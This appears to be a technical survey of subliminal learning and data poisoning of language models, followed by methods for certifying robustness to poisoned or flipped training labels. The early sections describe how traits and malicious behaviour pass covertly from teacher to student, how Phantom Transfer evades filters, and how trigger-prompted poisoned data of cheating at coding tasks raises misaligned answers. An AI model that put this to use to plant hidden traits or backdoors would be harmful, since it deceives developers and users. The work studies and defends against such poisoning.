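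Enough correct labels can stop the drift. If an input has m correct labels and k labels predicted by the model, their gradients cancel when the wrong class has probability k/(k + m). With one correct label and two predicted ones, that probability is 2/3, so the model keeps predicting the wrong class. With two correct labels and one predicted one, the probability falls below 1/2, and the predicted label then switches to the correct class.

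Replacing every recorded label with a trained classifier's top predicted class flips exactly the labels that the classifier gets wrong. With 3% training error on 50,000 images, that is 1,500 flips. A certificate for any 1,500 flips would cover this change, but it would also have to cover the most damaging 1,500 flips an attacker could choose.

Language models usually train on sampled text, so the label is a token drawn at random. If the model itself generates the token, class k appears with probability pₖ. Each token still exerts a force, but the average force is Σ pₖ(p − eₖ) = p − p = 0. If the tokens come from another distribution r, the average force is p − r, so even a slight difference between p and r adds a steady component to the updates.

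### Why a shared starting point matters

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from outputs that have no visible connection with the trait. They also proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step Δ on its own objective, and the student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs.

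Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the central step. Let J be the Jacobian, at θ₀, of the outputs that the student copies. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ, so for squared error the student's step is

δ = ηJᵀJΔ

Its inner product with the teacher's step is

Δᵀδ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step cannot move the student away from the teacher. Since Δ points along the negative gradient of the teacher's objective, the student's loss on that objective also falls to first order, unless JΔ is zero. For cross-entropy, the Fisher information matrix replaces JᵀJ. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the conclusion still holds.

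A teacher and a student each have two parameters, a and b, and both start at (0, 0). The teacher moves to (0.2, 0), and the student is trained to match it on a single output, a + 2b. The student's output is 0 and the teacher's is 0.2. One step with η = 0.1 moves the student to (0.02, 0.04). Most of that movement is in b, which did not change in the teacher, but the student's distance to the teacher still falls from 0.2 to 0.184. If training continues until the outputs match, the student ends at (0.04, 0.08), where its change in a is a fifth of the teacher's.

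If the student starts at (0.5, 0), its output is 0.5, so matching the teacher means lowering a, although the teacher's training raised it. The student still gets closer to the teacher's parameters, but it moves against the direction in which training moved the teacher. In a nonlinear network, the two models' Jacobians also differ, so the student may not even get closer.

The theorem allows the transfer to be zero. Zhang and Chen also stress that the theorem covers only the student's first step. Later steps start from different parameters, where the Jacobians are different, and the linear approximation is unreliable when the teacher has moved far from θ₀.

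Many language-model experiments also fall outside it because their teacher is the student's own base model with an added system prompt, such as an instruction to love owls, so Δ is zero. The prompt changes what the model computes. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the transfer to a single steering vector, which is a vector added to the model's internal activations.

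### Small steps that add up

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated subliminal learning on MNIST, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using the first ten. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, against 10% by chance, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

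The student's updates pointed only slightly towards better digit recognition. The cosine between the gradient for copying the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits averaged 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and it was positive on 78% of the about 295 training steps. If we treat the steps as independent, equal in length and measured against a fixed direction, the average alignment adds up to 295 × 0.0075 ≈ 2.2 step lengths. Random fluctuations large enough to make the cosine negative on 22% of steps would typically add up to only 0.17 step lengths.

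Kitkana and Arora then removed the aligned part of the gradient whenever it was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the tiny alignment caused the transfer. The method's weakness as a defence is that computing the aligned part requires knowing the trait. A milder method, which penalises departures from the original outputs early in training, still left accuracy at 49.0%.

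Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that a shared starting point was necessary in this setting. They also explain why noise works better than real images. Structured images may leave JΔ close to zero, while noise excites many directions in the network. The number of extra outputs limits how many directions the student can copy.

Zhang and Chen tested a more ordinary channel by training a teacher on digits and clothing, with the labels of trousers and sandals swapped, and having a student copy only its digit scores. A narrow student network made the swap 41% as often as its teacher, small convolutional networks almost never did, and a simulated quantum network did so 95% as often. For the narrow network, Zhang and Chen calculated that the digit scores reveal about 45% of the parameter change relevant to the swap, the counterpart of the one fifth in the two-parameter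 example. In this experiment, the swapped labels' effect on the student therefore depended on which outputs it copied.

### Number sequences and the weak score of one sample

In the language-model version, a teacher is prompted to love an animal and then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes acquires the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained Qwen on sequences from GPT-4o, the effect fell almost to zero. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that even closely related models from different checkpoints did not always pass a trait on. The near-zero effect between GPT-4o and Qwen agrees with the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment.

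How much does one such sequence contribute? Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, score a response r to a prompt by its preference gap:

G(r) = log P(r | biased system prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral system prompt)

A positive gap means the biased prompt makes the response more likely. The average of G over responses that the biased teacher writes is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. A single response can still have a negative gap.

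At the start of training, a sample's gap correlated only weakly with how far a step on that sample moved the student in the direction of the trait, at 0.05 to 0.27 across two models and two traits. Liu and colleagues then sorted the samples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each. After 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with its student's drift at 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this improvement is expected because averaging removes noise, and ten students are few. Still, the results show that a score can predict the effect of a large group even when it is nearly useless for judging a single sample.

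The drift also affected behaviour. A student trained on number sequences from a malicious teacher gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time, and penalising movement along the measured direction reduced this to 6.45%. The link was weaker in Llama than in Qwen, where students trained on high-gap groups clearly showed more of the trait.

### Phantom Transfer

A trait can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting point, so using a teacher from another model family is not a sufficient precaution. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed this with teachers that answered ordinary instructions under a system prompt asking for brevity and a positive attitude to a target: Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Filters removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Students from several model families then trained on the remaining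 answers, and most came to favour the target.

After training on answers from Google's Gemma-3, GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite in 33% to 80% of test answers, depending on the target. For models trained on clean answers, the rate stayed near zero. A language model given the target and the method flagged at most 6% of the training answers, and removing those left the rates at 22% to 66%. When another model paraphrased every training answer, the rates were 8% to 60%.

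This is probably a different mechanism from the one in the theorem. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroyed the signal in the number experiments. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between ways of writing and particular subjects, so the trait can survive in the wording and framing of the answers. Open-ended instructions, which leave the teacher more freedom, worked much better than narrower ones. The researchers have not identified the features responsible.

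The strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. The corrupted documents discussed earlier behaved differently because clean text rarely affected how the model learned their pattern. Here the clean answers affect the same writing habits as the poisoned ones, so the average force p − r depends on the mixture.

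### Tracing the trait to documents

Phantom Transfer is a useful test for data attribution because the cause is known but the individual documents look harmless. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used its poisoned and clean datasets to test whether one could identify the trait and the documents that carry it. According to an AI-written summary, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), the study used 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart, and Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. It therefore did not test transfer between model families.

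GradDiff, a gradient-based method, received no information about the targets. For the four targets, its descriptions of internal features were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. These themes match the targets but are broader. A comparison method based on activations gave descriptions less clearly related to the targets.

A separate task was to find the responsible documents when the target was known. MAGIC, an existing attribution method, scores documents one at a time, while the new SwapMagic scores the exchange of a document for its twin. The table shows how often the student mentioned the target after training on the altered data. The rate for the poisoned set was 63% when no documents were replaced.

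| How the documents were chosen | 1% of poisoned answers replaced by clean twins | 50% of clean answers replaced by poisoned twins |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

Single-document scores worked fairly well for removing the trait but failed for building it up. A likely reason is that a document's score reflects everything in the answer, and its clean twin shares most of that content. Swapping the two cancels the shared part, much as the prediction cancels when a label is flipped. This leaves the difference between the two ways of answering, which is probably where the trait lies.

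The result also suggests that the signal is not spread entirely evenly. Replacing 1% of the answers, about 40, halved the rate, but the remaining 99% still produced a rate of 31%, so those 40 were not the whole cause. Replacing documents generally worked better than deleting them, but replacement also adds clean data, which helped even when the documents were chosen at random. Rosser and colleagues call Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test, and their methods took a lot of computation.

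*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) estimates the trait's direction without scoring single samples. It compares the fine-tuning updates from several datasets by the same teacher, suppresses the directions in which the updates disagree, and bases the estimate on their average.

### One label against a whole labelling

A sample's effect can also depend on the other samples in the training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with the same special system prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, the rate under the special prompt rose to 16%.

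They explain this with a regression model, and an example with two samples shows how it can work. The task is a feature of size 3 and the special prompt is a feature of size 1, with weights u and v. The poisoned sample has both features and label 1, so fitting it requires 3u + v = 1. The smallest weights that fit are u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, so the prompt alone produces an output of 0.1. Adding a clean sample that has the task, no special prompt and label 0 also requires 3u = 0. Then v must be 1, and the prompt alone produces an output of 1. Removing the same poisoned sample therefore changes that output by 0.1 when it is the only sample and by 1 when the clean sample is also in the dataset.

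A score computed on one dataset can therefore mislead on another. A sound per-sample bound that covers both datasets avoids this problem, but small bounds can add up to a large total when many labels are replaced. The earlier bound for regularised logistic regression is |q − y|‖x‖/(λn), again with n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and inputs of length 1. If the teacher's probabilities differ from the recorded labels by 0.03, each replacement can move θ by at most 0.0003. The bounds for all 10,000 replacements add up to 3, and a change in θ of that size could reverse a prediction made with probability 0.9.

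Whether θ can really move that far depends on how the changes combine, which the separate bounds leave open. For a known set of new labels, strong convexity gives a sharper limit on the total movement:

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ‖Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ‖ / (λn)

If the 10,000 terms point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 3 and θ moves by at most 0.03. If they all point the same way, the sum has a length of 300 and θ can move by up to 3. The per-sample bounds are the same in both cases. A certificate for "at most k changed labels" has the same difficulty with a new teacher, because k must equal n unless some of the teacher's labels match the records exactly.

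## Bounding the parameters through every step of training

Deep networks have many minima, so the strong-convexity bound for regularised logistic regression does not extend to them, and a guarantee has to follow the training procedure itself. Sosnin and colleagues developed Abstract Gradient Training to provide such a guarantee. After every training step, it computes a lower and an upper limit that each parameter would stay within under any allowed change to the data. The two limits are equal at the start, because training begins from known parameters, and move apart as the effects of possible changes accumulate.

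### From datasets to parameters

Let D′ be any dataset that the perturbation model allows, and let J(θ) be any quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test input. Suppose Θ is a region of parameter space that contains M(D′) for every D′. Then

max over D′ of J(M(D′)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ)

The left side is the worst case over datasets, and the right side is the worst case over parameters. The inequality holds because Θ contains every model on the left and perhaps others.

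The right side is much easier to handle. A box around ten parameters can be described with only twenty numbers, and existing methods for verifying neural networks can bound J over that box.

The guarantee still depends on a fixed data order, starting point and hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). If altered data led a developer to stop training earlier, for example, the resulting model could lie outside Θ. But the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the training run, including the order of the samples.

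### A single training step

The simplest version of the method uses interval arithmetic. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends, so [−1, 2] times [3, 4] is [−4, 8].

Consider a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), and the loss (f(x) − y)². Suppose that after earlier training steps, w is in [0.9, 1.1] and a is in [1.8, 2.2], and the next sample has x = 1 and y = 1.

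- **Forward pass.** The hidden unit's value lies in [0.9, 1.1]. Multiplying by a puts the output in [1.62, 2.42].
- **Loss gradient.** The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2(f(x) − y), which lies in [1.24, 2.84]. If the label could be anything from 0 to 1, the interval would be [1.24, 4.84].
- **Backward pass.** For the unchanged label, multiplying the slope by the hidden value gives a gradient for a in [1.12, 3.12]. Multiplying it by a instead gives a gradient for w in [2.23, 6.25].

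If w could be either positive or negative, the hidden unit might be on or off. The ReLU's slope could then be anywhere in [0, 1], and the gradient intervals would widen to include zero. If the perturbation model allows changes to the input, x is an interval too.

The method then uses the limits on the batch's average gradient to update the parameter limits. The new lower limit is the old one minus the learning rate times the *largest* possible average gradient, and the new upper limit is the old one minus the learning rate times the smallest.

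In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) also adapted CROWN, an existing algorithm that bounds a network's outputs by linear functions instead of constants. They found that CROWN was usually tighter for deep networks, while plain intervals could be tighter for shallow, wide ones, so they computed both at each step and kept the tighter limits.

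### Combining the gradients of a batch

Averaging intervals that allow every sample to change would give sound but very loose bounds when an attacker can change only a few. Sosnin and colleagues use a separate rule for each perturbation model. Suppose the four samples in a batch have gradients −2, −1, 1 and 2 for some parameter, which average 0, and one sample may change.

- **Removal.** The average is highest when the sample with the smallest gradient is missing, which gives (−1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 0.67. By the same reasoning, it is at least −0.67.
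- **Replacement.** An arbitrary new sample could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training has to clip every entry of each sample's gradient to a range [−κ, κ]. With κ = 2, the worst replacement turns the −2 into 2, which raises the average to 1. The lowest possible average is −1.
- **Bounded change.** Suppose the allowed changes could raise the four gradients by at most 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The worst choice is the third sample, which raises the average by 0.8/4 = 0.2.

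For n changed samples, the rules select the n worst ones. When the gradients are intervals, the upper limit uses their upper ends and the lower limit uses their lower ends. Clipping changes the training procedure, so a guarantee against replacement applies only to a model trained with clipping.

The rules treat each parameter separately, which makes the computation fast but the bounds looser. Suppose a second parameter has the opposite gradients, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The two averages sum to zero whichever sample is removed. But the box contains the point where both are 0.67, because the upper bounds come from removing the first sample for one parameter and the last sample for the other.

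The rules also allow n changed samples in *every* batch. A dataset with n changes in total never has more than n in one batch, so the guarantee covers it, but it also covers much stronger attackers. If the attacker cannot influence the order of the data, one can instead estimate how many changed samples a batch is likely to contain, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

Allowing for label flips in classification widens the bounds considerably, because a flip moves the label across its whole range. On a small artificial dataset, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues obtained bounds about as wide for 5 flipped labels per batch as for 200 slightly altered inputs. In regression, a label change has less effect than an input change of the same size, since the label enters only the backward pass.

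### Two steps by hand

The model is θx with loss (θx − y)², θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The batch is four copies of (x, y) = (1, 1), except that one of the four labels can take any value from 0 to 1.

**Step 1.** Each unchanged sample has gradient 2(0 − 1) = −2. The fourth sample's gradient lies between −2 and 0, so the average lies between −2 and −1.5. The update puts θ in [0.15, 0.20].

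**Step 2.** The gradient of an unchanged sample, 2(θ − 1), now lies in [−1.7, −1.6], and the fourth sample's gradient lies in [−1.7, 0.4]. The lowest possible average is −1.7, and the highest is (−1.6 × 3 + 0.4)/4 = −1.1. The new lower limit is 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26, and the new upper limit is 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37.

The true range is slightly narrower. Let m be the average label, which is between 0.75 and 1. Each update replaces θ with 0.8θ + 0.2m, so after two steps θ equals 0.36m and lies in [0.27, 0.36].

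The slack arises because θ appears twice in the update, as the starting point and inside the gradient. The lower limit of 0.26 combines a starting point of 0.15 with the gradient at θ = 0.20, although no single model has both. In real training, a model with a lower θ takes a larger step upwards, so each update multiplies the distance between two models by 0.8. The interval calculation leaves out this connection and multiplies the existing width by 1.2.

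| Steps | True range of θ | Interval method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.13 to 1.43 |
| 20 | 0.74 to 0.99 | −3.80 to 5.53 |

Suppose the model classifies x = 2 as positive if its output exceeds 0.5. After two steps, the interval method puts the output in [0.52, 0.74] and certifies the prediction. After ten steps, the true range is [1.34, 1.79], even further from the threshold, but the method's interval is [0.26, 2.86], so the method cannot certify the prediction.

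With b copies in the batch instead of four, the interval after t steps has width (1.2ᵗ − 1)/b, while the true width is (1 − 0.8ᵗ)/b. With a batch of 400, the interval is 0.013 wide after ten steps but 3.7 wide after forty. Sosnin and colleagues likewise found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

The method can also handle a teacher that changes every label slightly. If each of the four labels may fall by at most 0.03, the interval is 0.16 wide after ten steps, while the true width is 0.027. The method doesn't have to treat these small changes as full label flips, but the slack still grows at the same rate.

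### Exact limits from optimisation

One can write the whole training run as a single optimisation problem instead of passing intervals from step to step. Its variables include the altered data and the parameters after every step, and its constraints are the equations of training. A binary variable for each sample indicates whether the attacker has changed it, and another for each ReLU indicates whether the unit is active. Minimising and maximising each final parameter gives its exact limits.

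This problem is a mixed-integer program, meaning it has both on-off and continuous variables. It also has quadratic constraints, because the network multiplies weights by activations and both are variables. Such problems are very hard to solve in general. The exact version covers squared error and hinge loss (the loss of a support vector machine) but not cross-entropy.

Two relaxations simplify the problem and keep the limits sound. The first lets the on-off variables take any value between 0 and 1, so an attacker could flip half of one label and half of another. The second replaces each product with linear inequalities. For example, if two factors that can range from 0 to 1 both equal 0.5, the inequalities allow their product to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25.

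Sosnin and colleagues compared the methods on half-moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, with 128 training samples. They trained a support vector machine with ten parameters and allowed one label flip. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals, with the running time in brackets.

| Method | One step at a time | All steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2.2 s) | – |
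| Both relaxations | 311.3 (66 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
| Relaxed on-off variables, exact products | 296.4 (4,418 s) | 201.9 (33,157 s) |
| Exact on-off variables, relaxed products | 207.5 (355 s) | 16.6 (9,020 s) |
| Exact | 198.5 (290 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

They then retrained the model with each of the 128 possible flips. For every parameter, at least one flip reached the lower limit of 15.3's box and at least one reached the upper limit, so the exact limits could not be tighter.

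The interval result is 22 times as wide as the exact one. Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the excess width, because passing only a box between steps loses information about which label was flipped and how the parameters move together. Solving all steps together tightens the bounds a lot only if the on-off variables stay exact. Relaxing the products then loosens the bounds very little in this example.

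Even the exact limits left a small gap when Sosnin and colleagues used them to certify predictions. Each parameter reaches its limit under some flip, but no flip brings all ten to their limits at once. A region with slanted sides can exclude some of these impossible combinations of parameter values, but each side requires solving one more optimisation problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, extends the mixed-integer approach.

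### Larger networks

For larger models, Sosnin and colleagues used only the interval version, which typically less than doubles the training time.

In their regression test, a network with 50 hidden units, trained in batches of 10,000 samples, predicted household electricity consumption. They obtained useful limits on the test error even when every sample could change slightly. The limits were looser for wider or deeper networks and loosened faster at higher learning rates.

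The MNIST experiment allowed only label flips. It first compressed each image to 32 numbers without using the labels, so flips could not affect this stage. It then compared Abstract Gradient Training's certified accuracy, the share of test images proved to be classified correctly, with published results for two other methods. Randomised smoothing, which bases its predictions on randomly altered labels, certified less than Abstract Gradient Training when there were few flips, but more when there were many. Deep Partition Aggregation, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote, certified more at every number of flips.

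The voting ensemble had 3,000 models and took about 20 hours to train, whereas Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. The ensemble also replaces the original model. Voting is the better choice for someone who needs the strongest guarantee and can choose the learning method, but its certificate does not show how sensitive an ordinary network is. Intervals are especially loose for cross-entropy with many classes, which puts Abstract Gradient Training at a disadvantage in classifying ten digits.

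In the remaining tests, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layers of pre-trained networks. One network classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They first trained it without drusen, the rarest of the three abnormal classes, and then fine-tuned it with added drusen images that an attacker might have mislabelled. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 drusen labels in each batch (20%) could be wrong, so fine-tuning was provably worthwhile up to that point.

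This test also included backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters training images and later the test image. Even with clean training data, changing test pixels by only 0.009 lowered the certified accuracy below 50%. This drop came from the network's sensitivity to its input, not from the training labels.

In the other fine-tuning test, a model predicted steering angles from road images. Fine-tuning on a video with difficult lighting reduced the error on that video. The certified limit on the error rose with the number of labels that could be wrong, and how fast it rose depended strongly on how far off each label could be.

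### Guarantees about new data

The same parameter regions can be used to bound the generalisation gap. Uniform stability requires a bound on the effect of replacing one sample in *any* dataset, while Abstract Gradient Training bounds this effect for the observed dataset. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) connects the two by also considering datasets that differ from the observed one in k samples.

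For each k, they compute a bound Uₖ on how much one further replacement could change the average loss on new data. They then take B, the largest value of Uₖe^(−βk), so that more distant datasets count for less. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the observed dataset, the expected generalisation gap is at most

B · exp(β√((n/2) ln(1/δ)) + nβ²/8)

With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. Estimating the average loss from a separate validation set adds a small further chance of failure.

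The calculation needs a finite bound even when all n samples change. Clipping limits the parameters in this case, because each step can move a parameter by at most the learning rate times κ. One run with all n samples replaceable is enough for a sound result, and more runs with smaller k make it tighter.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker obtained bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other sound methods, in tests ranging from the half-moons dataset to classifiers of hateful tweets. The tweet classifiers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. Only the small classifier on top was trained, so the guarantee does not cover changes to the language model's training data. The bounds also limit the gap averaged over possible datasets, and the limit for the observed dataset is considerably looser.

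### Barrier certificates

Interval limits widen because the slack from each step carries over into the next. A barrier certificate, a tool from control theory, instead relies on a property that every step preserves. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training by treating it as a dynamical system whose state is θ and whose input is the possibly altered data.

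A parameter vector counts as unsafe if poisoning has reduced its test accuracy by more than a chosen amount. The barrier is a function B(θ) that satisfies three conditions:

- B(θ) ≤ 0 at every possible starting point.
- B(θ) > 0 at every unsafe θ.
- If B(θ) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after a training step on any allowed data.

Training therefore starts with B at most 0, keeps it there and never reaches an unsafe θ.

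In the worked example, suppose θ is unsafe above 1.2. Then B(θ) = θ − 1 is a barrier. It equals −1 at the start and is positive whenever θ exceeds 1.2. Because m never exceeds 1, the next value, 0.8θ + 0.2m, is at most 1 whenever θ is. So θ never exceeds 1, whereas the interval method's upper limit passes 1.2 at the ninth step.

Nobody knows how to write down such a function for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as B. They first train between 1,500 and 5,000 models on data with different amounts of poisoning and collect the models' parameters. They then adjust B until it satisfies the conditions on those parameters, and test it on fresh training runs.

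If B violated the conditions in more than a fraction ε of such runs, the probability that N independent runs would all pass is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. With N = 1,800 and ε = 0.0051, this bound is about 0.0001. Passing all 1,800 runs thus gives 99.99% confidence that B violates the conditions in at most about 0.5% of runs.

The table shows some of the results. The empirical radius is the largest change to the training images at which the sampled models still met the accuracy target. The certified radius has the statistical guarantee. For MNIST, the radius limits the change to each pixel. For the other two datasets, it limits the length of the vector of all pixel changes in an image.

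| Dataset and network | Share of images altered | Accuracy target | Empirical radius | Certified radius | Violations at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), ResNet | 90% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.5% |

The ResNets have about 11 million parameters, far more than the ten in the exact half-moons test. The runs took between 13 minutes and well over two hours. Taheri and colleagues certified larger radii against backdoor attacks than RAB, a method based on randomised smoothing. On MNIST with an 80% accuracy target, for example, they certified a radius of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for RAB.

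These guarantees are limited because they concern only runs drawn at random from the sampling procedure. An attacker could look for one of the rare violations or use a kind of attack that the samples do not represent. The proof that training stays safe also requires the third condition to hold at every intermediate step, but the sampled parameters come only from the start and end of training. The same probability calculation would work for the final accuracies alone, without any barrier, so it is unclear how much the barrier adds to the statistical guarantee.

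Training is also random in practice. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, ICML 2026) presents a version for this case, in which the barrier also depends on the training step t. The barrier must be at most 1 − ρ at the start and at least 1 for unsafe parameters at the final step, and its expected value must never rise during training.

If B is never negative, these conditions imply that the final parameters are safe with probability at least ρ. For example, if ρ = 0.9, B starts at no more than 0.1. B is at least 1 at unsafe parameters, so if more than 10% of runs ended there, the expected final value of B would exceed 0.1, which the conditions rule out.

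Including the training step also solves a problem with defining safety. An untrained network has very low accuracy, so it would be unsafe by the standard for a finished model. The earlier version compares the poisoned and clean models at the same step, and both are equally poor at the start. In the later version, the condition on unsafe parameters applies only at the final step. Taheri and Zamani again tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and still used sampled runs to find and check B. The probability that a training run ends safely if B satisfies the conditions is therefore separate from the confidence that B satisfies them.

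### Comparing the guarantees

| | Intervals | Exact optimisation | Barrier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Removal, replacement, bounded changes to inputs and labels | The same | Bounded changes to inputs |
| Initial parameters | Fixed | Fixed | Drawn at random |
| Knowledge of the model | Full | Full | Sampled training runs |
| Object of the guarantee | Every parameter, and predictions derived from them | The same | Test accuracy of the whole model |
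| Cases covered | Every allowed dataset | Every allowed dataset | All but a small share of sampled cases, with stated confidence |
| Main cost | Loose limits after many steps | Very long computation | Thousands of training runs |

Taheri and colleagues criticise interval methods because their bounds loosen during training and depend on the architecture. Their own method scales to larger networks and needs no details of the architecture, but it does not cover every allowed dataset or apply to label changes. For a flipped label, the options are exact optimisation, so far demonstrated on very small models, and intervals, which are fast and sound but may be too wide to certify a prediction even when no flip could change it.

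## Certificates against flipped labels: very wide networks and voting ensembles

A prediction can be certified without bounding the parameters, by working out how many training labels an attacker could flip without changing the predicted class for a given test input. If five well-chosen flips can change the class but no four can, the prediction has a certified radius of four. A method that always finds this number is exact, and one that sometimes returns a smaller number, but never a larger one, is still sound.

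### Very wide networks and kernels

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the overlap between gradients that lets a training step on one sample change the output for another. It is the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, averaged over the random starting parameters:

Qᵢⱼ = E[∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ∇f(xⱼ)]

In an ordinary network, the gradients change as θ moves, and so does the kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, who introduced the kernel in 2018, showed that it changes less during training as the layers get wider. In an infinitely wide network it stays fixed, so a table with one number for each pair of inputs describes the whole course of training.

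Chen and colleagues connected this result to support vector machines in 2021. If an infinitely wide network trains with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer's weights, it makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses the NTK as its kernel. With labels +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

Σ αᵢyᵢQₜᵢ

Training sets the weights αᵢ, which lie between 0 and a constant C. A smaller C means stronger regularisation. The network's parameters no longer appear, so the only unknowns are the labels and one weight per training sample.

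### LabelCert

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) used this equivalence in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* to build a method, LabelCert. It searches for the set of at most r label flips that pushes the above sum furthest towards the other class. If the sum keeps its sign, no set of r or fewer flips can change the prediction. If it does not, those flips are a successful attack.

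The difficulty is that every new set of labels also changes the trained weights αᵢ, so the search contains a second optimisation problem. But training a support vector machine is a convex problem, and simple conditions identify its solutions. Let mᵢ = yᵢ Σⱼ αⱼyⱼQᵢⱼ be the margin of sample i, which is positive if the model classifies the sample correctly. The weights solve the training problem exactly when every sample fits one of these cases:

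- αᵢ = 0 and mᵢ ≥ 1
- αᵢ = C and mᵢ ≤ 1
- αᵢ is between 0 and C, and mᵢ = 1

LabelCert adds these conditions as constraints, with two on-off variables per sample to record the case and another to record the label.

The constraints still contain products, such as z = yα, but one factor is always a label. Linear inequalities can express such a product exactly:

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α

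For y = 1 these constraints leave only z = α, and for y = −1 only z = −α. LabelCert therefore solves a mixed-integer linear program. This is easier than the exact optimisation of whole training runs, which has to multiply two continuous variables, for which no such rewriting exists. The time LabelCert takes can still grow exponentially with the number of labels.

A variant, the collective certificate, covers a whole test set at once. It adds a binary variable for each test input to record whether the prediction has changed, and finds the label flips that change the most predictions. This is closer to a realistic attack than certifying each prediction separately, because an attacker has to choose one set of flips for the training set, while separate certificates allow different flips for each test input.

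### Findings on architecture

Because LabelCert can handle only a few hundred labels, Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and often train on very few labelled nodes. The datasets included citation networks, Wikipedia pages, political blogs and artificial graphs with 200 nodes. Most datasets had ten labelled nodes per class.

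The table shows the collective results for a two-class version of Cora-ML, a citation network. GCN is a standard graph neural network, SGC is the same network without the ReLU function, and MLP is an ordinary neural network that ignores the links. Each entry is the share of 50 test predictions that stay the same under the worst label flips, averaged over five random seeds.

| Flips among 20 labels | GCN | SGC | MLP |
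|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 89% | 66% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 44% |
| 3 | 47% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 44% | 46% | 39% |
| 5 | 44% | 45% | 38% |
| 6 | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 17% |

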